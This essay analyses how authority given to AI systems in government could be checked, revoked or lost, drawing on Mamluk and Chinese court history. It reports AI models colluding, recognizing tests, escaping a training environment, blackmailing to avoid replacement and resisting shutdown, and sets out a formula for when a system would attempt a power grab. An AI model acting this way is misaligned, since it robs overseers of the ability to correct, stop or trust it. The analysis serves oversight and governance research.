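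A second model used as an auditor can also miss mistakes it shares with the system it audits. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An audit office would do better to test its model on known errors of the system it audits than to assume that a model from another company makes different mistakes.

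Instructions can also set copies of the same system against each other. In a test by Anthropic, three groups of Claude agents had orders to convert the same software into three different programming languages and ended up attacking one another over the workspace, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026). Shared weights therefore don't guarantee shared aims. An agency could use this by telling the copy in the audit office to look for faults in the spending department's work and judging that copy by what it finds. This would give the copy something like the motive that Madison wanted officials to have, but rival copies may fight in ways nobody intended.

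A plain prohibition is less dependable. Removing the ban on sharing from the quiz prompt raised collusion in 8 of Tan and colleagues' 14 models, so the ban helped somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded with the ban in place but did so in 55 percent of opportunities without it. Another model colluded in 73 percent of opportunities despite the ban, and less often without it.

Permissions can limit what a copy does regardless of what it is inclined to do. If the copy in the tax agency has no way to send instructions to the central bank, it can't take part in a plan that needs the central bank. In the toy model, if one essential office has a firm barrier of this kind, the chance that all ten join is zero. The July agents found ways around the barriers between them, so an office that relies on permissions has to keep checking that the permissions work.

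### Testing before appointment

A large benefit of using the same AI model in many offices is that testing one copy provides information about all of them. No human civil service can match this, because a ministry can't put a new auditor through thousands of simulated temptations before hiring her, and if it could, it would learn little about her colleagues.

If a model has a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 independent tests is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.95. An agency that sees no failure in 3,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the result applies to every office that runs the model. Ten different models would need 30,000 tests in total for the same confidence in each, which is another disadvantage of using different models.

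This holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Copies that share a fault can also share the ability to recognize a test, and then all of them would pass and still have the fault. Anthropic's alignment researchers caution that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated. A model can also mistake real use for a test. In one security incident that Anthropic reviewed, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the real internet while stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation.

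An agency would also need to test the arrangements it will actually use. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, a model's behaviour in pairs predicted how much groups of up to 16 copies colluded with a median error of 2 percentage points, but the median error was 7 points for groups of 64 or 128. Testing one copy or a pair could miss behaviour that appears only when a hundred copies share a system. Separate instructions and tools in each office make test results harder to apply there.

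Rare faults are still hard to catch in testing. A fault that appears once in 100,000 runs has only about a 3 percent chance of showing up in 3,000 tests. If a government then uses the model a million times, it should expect the fault about ten times. That may be tolerable if the result is a mistaken tax bill, but it may not be in an office where one failure is enough to do lasting harm.

Finding a fault also depends on someone having a reason to look for it. The Foundation for American Innovation considers a model with a hidden bias running on thousands of government workstations. It argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a bias that favours an AI company or another outsider. The president's staff would have less reason to look for a bias that favoured the president, so an office that answers to the legislature or the courts would also need to be able to run the tests.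 It would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model, because a single update can replace the copies in every office on the same day.

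## Is authority given to an AI system easier to take back?

In principle, taking back authority is much easier with an AI system than with an elected president, because a supplier can replace every copy of a model with one update, and whoever runs the computers can switch it off without a hearing or a vote. In practice, someone also has to notice that the system needs removing, decide to remove it, and manage without it afterwards. The US military tried to remove an AI system in 2026 and had already postponed its deadline by a month when a court ruled against the government.

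### Ways to remove a president or an AI system

| Way to take authority back | Who has to agree | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular election | Voters | Up to a full term |
| Impeachment of a US president | A majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate | Weeks to months |
| No-confidence vote in a prime minister | Usually a majority of the legislature | Days |
| Withdrawing an AI system's permissions | Whoever administers them | Seconds to hours |
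| Replacing an AI model | The office that uses it, often with a supplier | Minutes to more than a year |
| Switching an AI system off | Whoever runs the computers | Seconds to hours |

A US president stays in office as long as 34 of the 100 senators refuse to convict. The Senate has held four presidential impeachment trials and convicted nobody. It came within one vote of removing Andrew Johnson in 1868. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Donald Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten fewer than the Constitution requires. He had already left the presidency by then, so the main question was whether he could hold office again.

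South Korea suspends an impeached president before the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove him. When 204 of the 300 members of the National Assembly voted to impeach President Yoon on 14 December 2024, he lost his powers at once, months before the court removed him. An agency can suspend an AI system more easily, because it can act on a suspicion and switch the system back on if the suspicion proves wrong. Removing a president is usually final, which gives legislators a good reason to hesitate.

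One advantage of elections is that a president's term ends on a set date even if nobody has caught the president doing anything wrong, and a president who wants to stay has to win again. But an AI system's permissions often continue until somebody withdraws them. An agency could instead grant permissions that lapse unless an official renews them, though renewal could become a formality, as sign-off already has in some offices.

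### The right to remove a system and the means to do it

Authority is legally revocable if the principal has the right to take it back, technically revocable if someone has a working way to stop the delegate, and practically revocable if the principal can manage without the delegate afterwards. A principal may have both the legal right and the technical means to take authority back but be unable to use them because it depends on the delegate.

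The law gives an AI system no right to its post, but it protects the company that supplies the system. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

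Anthropic sued and won on most of its claims. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government therefore had the right to stop using Claude, and it lost because it had gone much further than that.

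Dismissing a delegate doesn't always end their power immediately. Suppose a company fires its purchasing manager, and the next day he orders a lorry-load of steel from a regular supplier. If nobody has told the supplier, and it reasonably believes he still has the job, the company may have to pay. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The doctrine mostly doesn't apply to the US federal government, because the Supreme Court held in 1947 that people who deal with the government take the risk that an official lacks the authority he seems to have.

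The common law treats a computer program as a tool rather than an agent, so the doctrine doesn't fit an AI system exactly. Still, a supplier that gets an order through a company's usual ordering system has as much reason to trust it as an order from the manager. A court could well hold the company to the order, although this is an inference, not settled law. A bank's computers may likewise keep accepting an access key until it expires or someone cancels it. Revoking an AI system's authority therefore requires telling everyone who relied on it and updating every machine that did.

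How quickly anyone can stop a model depends largely on where it runs. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. They came back on 1 July. Anthropic could act this fast because customers reached the models through its own servers.

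Once Anthropic had delivered a Claude model to the Pentagon, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. Anthropic also could not see what the military asked the model or enforce its bans by technical means. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could switch the model off. Under Secretary Emil Michael had worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation.

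An army has good reason to prevent a supplier from shutting off a model it uses. But that leaves one fewer party able to stop the model if it misbehaves, and it leaves control with the army, the party that finds the model most useful. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to recall, because no single party controls all the copies.

The June withdrawal also went ahead before anyone had settled the facts, whereas a president would have had a trial on them before losing office. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

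Officials can switch off an AI system without a trial, so they can act on incomplete evidence. This makes the system safer, but it also makes it easier for a government to misuse the power against a company it dislikes. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the result as licensing that is voluntary only in name. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

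Using the power has a downside for the government too. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the order as a warning to others not to build their future on American AI. The more a government worries about sending that message, the less willing it will be to switch off a model next time.

### Removing Claude from the US government

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's February order almost at once. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day. The federal personnel office blocked access too. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on 3 March, and by the end of that week the Treasury no longer had any Anthropic models. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, apparently before finding out who needed it, and told employees to "understand dependencies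 and identify potential alternatives".

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude had been the only AI model authorized for classified work, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes a Pentagon official describing a "whoa moment" when the leadership realized how much it might depend on one supplier. Before the ban, Hegseth had also threatened to use emergency production powers to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, so within one week the government treated the model as both essential and too dangerous to keep.

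Replacing an AI system takes longer than changing the software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A replacement also needs approval for military use. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said this takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

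Nobody has published a total cost, but the same report describes some of the work involved. Maven, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, used prompts and workflows that its maker, Palantir, had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir, whose Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than a billion dollars, would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Some staff had gone back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers stood to lose the agents they had built.

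A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach a deal before the deadline. Claude was still used to support operations against Iran after the ban, according to the report's sources.

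The deadline also moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have run out on 27 August. A memo in early March set a limit of 180 days, which ended on 2 September, and an almost identical memo dated 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September (Breaking Defense, 2026), 214 days after the original order. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, a month before the last deadline.

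There is no sign that Claude did anything to cause these delays. People defended it because it made their work easier, and that was enough to slow an order from the president. But they did not defy the order. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". An AI system that depended on such people to keep it in use would gain weeks or months, and probably not much more.

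The civilian offices and the Pentagon had the same legal right to drop Claude, and each could cut off its own users. They differed mainly in how much work they had built around it. Authority given to an AI system therefore becomes gradually harder to take back in practice, without any official deciding to give up control. A manager who connects one more workflow to the system makes it a little harder to remove, and has no particular reason to think about that.

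### A dismissal that lasted five days

People can become as hard to remove as software. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the power to dismiss him.

The OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman found that they could not run the company without him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 90 percent of the employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors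 who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

The board had complete legal power and could have locked Altman out of every building and account. It lost because the employees it needed could credibly threaten to work elsewhere, and they acted together. A single resignation would have changed little, but each employee could see the number of signatures on the letter growing.

An AI model lacks some of the advantages that helped Sam Altman return after OpenAI's board fired him. It can't accept a job at a rival company and take the staff with it. Users of a withdrawn model are usually scattered, and those who protested the loss of GPT-4o kept it available for a few more months but could not stop OpenAI from retiring it. Altman's return is a better guide to cases where the principal depends on the system's users. If an air force's planners can't produce a flight schedule without an AI system,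 a general who wants to remove it may be in much the same position as OpenAI's board.

Dependence on an AI system may also be harder to see in advance. OpenAI's directors knew that Altman had loyal employees, even if they misjudged how many, but an agency may learn how much it relies on a model only by switching it off. It could find out with less disruption by scheduling a one-day shutdown, warning people beforehand, and listing what stopped working. Hospitals and power companies already test their backup generators for the same reason.

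### A model of timely removal

Removal comes in time only if someone notices the problem, decides to act and then acts before the damage is done. As a toy model:

chance of timely removal = chance of noticing × chance of deciding to act × chance of acting in time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of someone noticing a problem with an AI system is 0.9, the chance of officials deciding to take back its authority once someone has noticed is 0.5, and the chance of the off switch working once they have decided is 0.9. The chance of all three happening is about 0.41. A perfect off switch would raise this only to 0.45, whereas raising the chance that officials decide to act from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.73. The overall chance can never be higher than the smallest of the three, so improving the switch achieves little if officials are reluctant to use it.

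One reason officials may be reluctant to switch off an AI system is that their agency depends on it. Suppose the agency would lose 100 points by keeping a system that is misbehaving, and 5 points by switching it off. If officials think there is a chance *q* that it is misbehaving, the average loss from keeping it is 100*q* points, so they should switch it off once *q* is above 5 percent. Suppose the agency then comes to rely on the system, so that it would lose 40 points by switching it off. Equally careful officials will wait until they are 40 percent sure, and a system that hides its misbehaviour well might never raise that much suspicion.

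A sudden self-coup looks very different in this model. Everyone notices when a president sends soldiers to the legislature, so the first number is close to 1. The hard parts are getting enough legislators to agree and then having an army that will enforce their vote. Physically stopping an AI system is usually the easy part, but noticing may be much harder, particularly if the officials who could remove the system depend on it for information.

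On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

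OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access during training. OpenAI did not bring back the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one instead.

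The company has since described a central system that tracks the model workloads on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is built to stop output if the system itself breaks down. That safeguard is as valuable as the speed, because a broken switch would otherwise leave the model running. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. The system also covers OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so it would not help with a model on a customer's classified network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly presents monitoring alongside other layers of protection, including isolated environments for models during research.

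In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a rule for deciding when to pause an activity. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In a Senate trial, by contrast, doubt keeps the president in office. If the rule applied to the alert on 20 September, the run continued for about two hours past the deadline. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

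Restricting one AI model may also shift its computing power to others. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power Astra had freed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

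If a model is easy to replace, officials lose less by removing it, which should make them more willing to do so. The authority then passes to another model, much as a vice president takes over from a president. If the new model comes from the same company, it may well share the fault that led to the removal.

Agencies can withdraw part of an AI system's authority and leave the rest in place. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's longer sequences of actions and restored limited access. An agency loses less from a partial withdrawal like this than from a complete one, so it is easier to decide on early. The June order against Anthropic could not work that way because the company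 had no means of cutting off only the users whom the order covered.

### Does the prospect of removal provoke an AI system?

Presidents take bigger risks when they are about to lose office. If AI systems did the same, every attempt to remove one would carry some danger, which might give officials another reason to delay removal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out what must be true for an AI system to rationally seek power over people. The system must be able to make plans and follow them through, and it must consider plans to gain power. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. A system that cares only about fetching a coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to take over a ministry if doing so would take longer than that.

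Even then, the system will make the attempt only if it prefers that to behaving well. Carlsmith lists five factors in that choice: how much the system would value success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how strongly the system objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best harmless alternative is. He intended the framework mainly for world takeover, but it also applies to smaller acts, such as resisting replacement.

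A simple formula, which is an inference from his account, puts these together. The system makes the attempt if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *B*

Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *S* the value of success, *F* the value of failure, *I* the strength of the system's inhibitions and *B* the value of its best harmless alternative. Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is 0, *I* is 10 and *p* is 0.3. The attempt is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 − 10 = 20 to the system. If the system expects to stay in its post and values that at 50, it doesn't make the attempt. If it learns that the agency will replace it next week, and *B* drops to 10, it does.

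Either of two changes to the same numbers would prevent this. If tighter permissions cut the chance of success to 0.15, the left side falls to 5, and even a system facing replacement does better by accepting it. The result is the same if training raises the system's inhibitions from 10 to 25. As Carlsmith points out, such details hardly matter for a system so capable that success is almost certain, but they matter a great deal for a moderately capable one.

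The formula also depends on the system wanting to keep its post. A president who leaves office loses power, income and sometimes his liberty, but an AI system might lose nothing it values. If its only goal is for the backlog of claims to be cleared, and its replacement will clear it faster, it is better off being replaced.

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of what models do when they face replacement. In the best-known test, a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Of the sixteen models tested, from several companies, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and three models from other companies did so in about 80 percent.

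Some of the models' written reasoning explicitly mentioned avoiding replacement. Anthropic also ran versions in which the company's aims didn't conflict with the model's, and the threat of replacement alone was enough to lead to blackmail. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the messages stated that its replacement would be more capable and share its values. That result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model cares only about its task.

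These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a real office. The researchers built the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement, and they made the executive's secret easy to find. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as sending pleas to the people in charge. Such a convenient secret is also a clue that the situation is staged, but this clue seems to have made blackmail less likely. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only about 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

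Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. Training can evidently change this behaviour. It is less certain how far the improvement extends to unfamiliar situations, because models can more easily recognize a well-known test and developers can more easily train for it. In other experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

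The incidents of 2026 point to a different motive. OpenAI's research model left its restricted environment in September to find the answer to a question and, as far as anyone has reported, not to escape removal. OpenAI also attributes part of the risk from its long-running model to persistence, which gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A system that resisted removal only to finish its job might, once the job was done, resist less than a president facing removal. But if an agency gives a system a task with no end, such as processing claims, the system never reaches that point.

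Governments sometimes make it easier for rulers to leave by promising them a pension or protection from prosecution, which raises *B* in the formula. Anthropic made a similar promise in November 2025, when it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because of behaviour it had seen in tests. This might reduce resistance from a model that identifies with its weights, as one variant in the self-concept experiments did, but it would not do so for a system whose goal was to finish a particular piece of work.

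An agency can also switch off an AI system without warning, so there is no period between notice and removal in which the system could resist. A democracy can't do the same with an elected leader. A defeated US president keeps full powers for about eleven weeks after the election, and Trump tried to overturn the 2020 result during that period. An agency loses this advantage if it depends on the system too heavily to remove it quickly. The Pentagon publicly announced its plan to remove Claude more than six months ahead and kept using the model in the meantime.

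## Is a powerful servant a closer comparison than an elected president?

An AI system lacks a president's mandate and legal standing, but some servants have come to rule without either. In 1250, slave-soldiers known as Mamluks killed the sultan of Egypt and took over his state. In imperial China, ministers and palace officials sometimes governed by controlling what reached the emperor. The Chinese minister is the closest match for an AI system in an office today, because his power came from handling documents. The Mamluks better illustrate what happens when a ruler threatens servants he depends on, but they had weapons, and most AI systems in government do not.

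### Egypt, 1250

For centuries Muslim rulers bought boys from abroad, many of them Turks, and trained them as soldiers. These soldiers were called Mamluks, from the Arabic word for "owned". Their owners usually freed them after training, and the most able became commanders with an income from land. Rulers hoped the Mamluks would be loyal because they had no relatives at court and owed their careers to their masters. Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240, promoted his own Mamluks to command and founded a corps called the Bahriyya.

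The sultan died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was in Egypt. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) reconstructs what followed from Arabic chronicles written during or soon after the events. The sultan's widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death with the help of a senior eunuch and the army's commander, and the three went on issuing orders in his name. Husam al-Din, the regent in Cairo, noticed that some new decrees reversed the sultan's earlier decisions. He and a friend eventually traced the signature on one of them to a servant's handwriting. Husam al-Din stayed on good terms with the commander in public while secretly urging the sultan's son, Turanshah, to hurry to Egypt and claim the throne.

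Turanshah joined the army early in 1250, and by April it had destroyed Louis's force and captured the king. The new sultan then began replacing his father's officials with companions he had brought from northern Mesopotamia. He dismissed Husam al-Din, sent Shajar al-Durr threatening letters demanding money and jewels, and broke a promise to give Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya. One chronicler says that when drunk he used to slice the tops off candles with his sword and shout that he would do the same to the Bahriyya.

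On 2 May a Mamluk attacked Turanshah after a banquet but only wounded him. Turanshah publicly blamed the Bahriyya, who now had little to lose by killing him. They surrounded the wooden tower where he had taken refuge and threatened to burn it. He offered Aqtay anything he wanted, but Aqtay no longer believed him. The Mamluks killed Turanshah as he ran for the Nile.

The chroniclers disagree about why nobody saved him. In one account, other commanders set out to help but gave up when the Mamluks told them he was already dead. In another, 23 conspirators had planned the killing, not all of them from the Bahriyya, and sergeants of a different elite regiment calmed soldiers who wanted to intervene. El-Merheb suspects a joint coup, partly because the Mamluks and the old sultan's other commanders agreed so quickly on how to share power. In both accounts, men with the force to stop the killing did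 not use it, much as most of Fujimori's ministers stayed in their posts.

### Rule through figureheads

The killers had an army but no accepted claim to the throne, so they made Shajar al-Durr sultan, explaining that she had been their master's wife and had run his realm. Several senior men declined to serve as her administrator before Aybak, who had been one of her husband's Mamluks, accepted.

According to Lev's *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (2023), preachers named Shajar al-Durr as ruler in Friday sermons for only three months. She then had to marry Aybak, who took a royal title, and a six-year-old prince from the old dynasty became the nominal sultan. For a while official documents carried the names of both Aybak and the boy, who was eventually imprisoned. When Aybak died in 1257, his son became the next nominal ruler. Two years later Qutuz, one of Aybak's own Mamluks, arrested the son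 and took power openly.

Mamluks went on ruling Egypt until 1517. Levanoni finds in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (2009) that the Mamluks remained ambiguous about the rules of succession and the source of a sultan's power. Servants who seize power can apparently govern for a long time without settling what gives them the right to rule.

A figurehead gives officials a familiar name to obey while other people make the decisions. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is an official who signs whatever it drafts, which gives its decisions her legal authority. But she may not realize that she has become a figurehead, whereas people in Cairo could easily guess who was making the decisions for a six-year-old.

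The Mamluks could also punish a figurehead who turned on them. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257, but nobody would support her and she was killed herself. An AI system cannot punish an official in this way, so the official could stop signing.

### How well the Mamluk comparison fits AI

Some writers on AI treat the Mamluks' seizure of power in 1250 as a precedent for AI takeover. On their account, a state created the Mamluks for its own purposes and trained them for years to be obedient. It gave them more and more responsibility, then lost control when a new ruler threatened to remove them. To take power, the Mamluks needed only to be good at an essential job and to act together in a crisis, not to be far more intelligent than their masters. They later controlled the buying and training of new Mamluks. An AI system would do the equivalent if it chose and trained its own successors.

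The comparison fits in one respect, which is that someone with low legal status can still hold power. Lev mentions a senior commander, Kushtughdi, who was discovered shortly before his death never to have been legally freed. The reigning sultan then bought him and freed him. Until then, soldiers had presumably taken orders from a man who was legally a slave. Similarly, people can act on what an AI system produces even if the law classes the system as property.

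The comparison also suggests that a change of leadership is a dangerous moment. The Mamluks had a place in the old sultan's government but could not be sure of one in the new sultan's. An AI system might be in a similar position when a new agency head plans to change suppliers, although this would matter only if the system cared about staying in use.

The comparison also simplifies the history, since the Mamluks were not perfectly obedient before the coup. Most of al-Salih Ayyub's Mamluks deserted him when he lost Damascus, shortly before he became sultan of Egypt. He kept buying more, though he must have known that training didn't guarantee loyalty.

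Lev also doubts that the Bahriyya won the battle of al-Mansura in February 1250, the victory that supposedly showed they were indispensable. The claim comes from a single chronicler, Ibn Wasil, whose history presents the Mamluks as the old sultan's true heirs. Lev doesn't think the Bahriyya were a close-knit group either. After Aybak had Aqtay murdered in January 1254, most of them fled to Damascus, which Lev interprets as individuals saving themselves rather than a faction acting together.

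If Lev is right, the coup depended less on any exceptional ability in the servants than on the sultan having antagonized almost everyone who might have defended him. This is worrying because it suggests that servants of modest ability can overthrow a weak ruler. But it also means that the Mamluks relied heavily on the consent of free commanders who had their own grievances. An AI system would likewise have to find people willing to stand aside.

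The Mamluks also had advantages that AI systems lack. They carried swords and could reach the sultan in person. They had money, land and careers to protect, and good reason to think that he meant to kill them. They had trained and fought together, which gave them some loyalty to one another, though it often failed. Copies of an AI model may make the same choice because they share weights, but that is different from taking a risk to protect a comrade. An administrator can withdraw an AI system's access from a computer, whereas Turanshah would have needed other soldiers willing to fight the Bahriyya to disarm them.

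This last difference depends on what people connect the system to. If a government gave an AI system control of armed drones, or of the security at the data centre where it runs, the comparison with the Mamluks would become much closer.

### Ministers who controlled the paperwork

Force matters less in the comparison Niu (2026) proposes in *The Chancellor Trap*. Niu distinguishes the right to decide, which a ruler keeps, from the practical capacity to govern, which can pass to whoever handles the ruler's information. The trap is that a ruler with too much to read comes to depend on people whose work takes too much effort to check. Niu illustrates this with three episodes from Chinese history.

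The first comes from the Qin court in the third century BC. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some stayed silent, some agreed it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and the rest became terrified of him. After that, the emperor could no longer expect honest answers from his officials about things he couldn't see for himself.

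After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could move them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide the order in which reports reached the emperor. They could sometimes influence his decisions without falsifying anything, for example by delaying a report of famine until after he had approved a military campaign.

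In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself. But one person couldn't deal with all the documents from the provinces, so a new body of secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write a different one. Approving a draft was much easier than working out another answer, so the draft usually became the decision. Although the emperor had abolished the whole office, the court soon depended on other people for the same work. An agency that replaces one AI model with another may likewise remain dependent on a model for the same work.

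Niu compares each of these cases to part of a modern AI system. The Tang eunuchs correspond to software that searches a store of documents and passes on only the few that seem most relevant. The Ming secretaries correspond to a language model that drafts replies. Both comparisons fit well. The US tax agency's AI agent, which assembles possible fraud cases for an official to decide, does some selecting and some drafting.

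The Qin comparison is looser. Niu likens Zhao Gao to the reward model, which some training methods use to score an AI model's answers and so shape what it learns to say. On that reading, the AI model resembles the frightened officials, who learned to give the answer that kept them safe. This is a good reason to doubt whether an AI adviser will tell its users things they don't want to hear, but it isn't an example of an adviser gaining power.

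The Chancellor Trap also falls short of an AI takeover. The Tang eunuchs used their position for their own benefit, but a drafting system may have no interests of its own. Officials could then lose practical control of their decisions without anyone else gaining it. However, a system that did have its own goals could pursue them much more easily in an office where nobody checked its drafts.

Niu's proposed remedies would help whether or not the system has aims. One is to record which documents the system found but left out, and why, so that an auditor could see whether it regularly dropped evidence in a taxpayer's favour. Another is to make officials ask for further evidence or write down their reasons before approving an important draft. A third is to attach a counter-argument to the draft and record how the official resolved the disagreement. These remedies take time, and agencies often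 adopt AI to save time, so Niu expects that governments would have to require them through purchasing rules and regulation.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. The study compares records from the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures and controversies involving AI, with a United Nations index of how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are. The statistical model compares each country with itself in other years, allows for a steady trend over time, and uses the previous year's index score.

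Countries were less likely to have any recorded AI incident after their online services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of at least one incident that year. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten countries. A 95 percent interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1 point. A second version of the test gives a statistically stronger result, but it uses only six countries because the other four had either an incident every year or none at all.

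The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people. Niu interprets this as a threshold effect, in which digital administration influences whether any failures come to light but not how many. The data don't separate those two questions cleanly. Niu describes the second test as covering only cases with a recorded incident, but it has the same 80 observations as the first, including some with no incidents.

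A larger problem is that the database records only failures that become public. Suppose a country has 20 AI failures in a year and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. The chance of at least one recorded incident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If better administration cuts the number of failures to 10, the chance falls to about 65 percent. If there are still 20 failures but each has only a 5 percent chance of becoming public, it falls to about 64 percent. The public record therefore looks almost the same whether the government has become safer or more secretive.

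Niu acknowledges this, writing that the data can't rule out that highly digital governments really are safer. Niu also cites two scandals as evidence that a government with few reported failures can still have serious ones. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to demand repayment from welfare recipients, and the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. Both countries had highly digital governments, and in both the harm built up for a long time with little public attention. These cases show that such hidden failures are possible, but not how common they are.

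Even proof that failures were staying hidden would not show that control had shifted to AI systems, because human officials can hide failures too. The UN index measures online services rather than the use of AI, and the study counts any recorded AI incident in a country, whether or not the government was involved.

An experiment could test the shift in control more directly. Researchers could give officials the same past cases, with drafts whose recommendations are assigned at random. Suppose officials grant 80 percent of borderline claims when the draft recommends granting them and 30 percent when it recommends refusal. The cases are the same, so the draft must account for the 50-point difference. A high approval rate in ordinary work would be much weaker evidence, since officials may approve most drafts because most drafts are right.

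### Three comparisons side by side

The last two rows of this table are inferences from the history and from what AI systems do now.

| | President attempting a self-coup | Slave-soldier | Chancellor or palace official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Election and a constitution | Purchase, training and promotion by a ruler | Appointment by a ruler, plus control of documents |
| Need for force | Usually needs the army's support | Belongs to an armed group | Little, as long as the ruler keeps approving drafts |
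| Visibility | High once the order goes out | Low while plotting, high during the attack | Low, sometimes even to the ruler |
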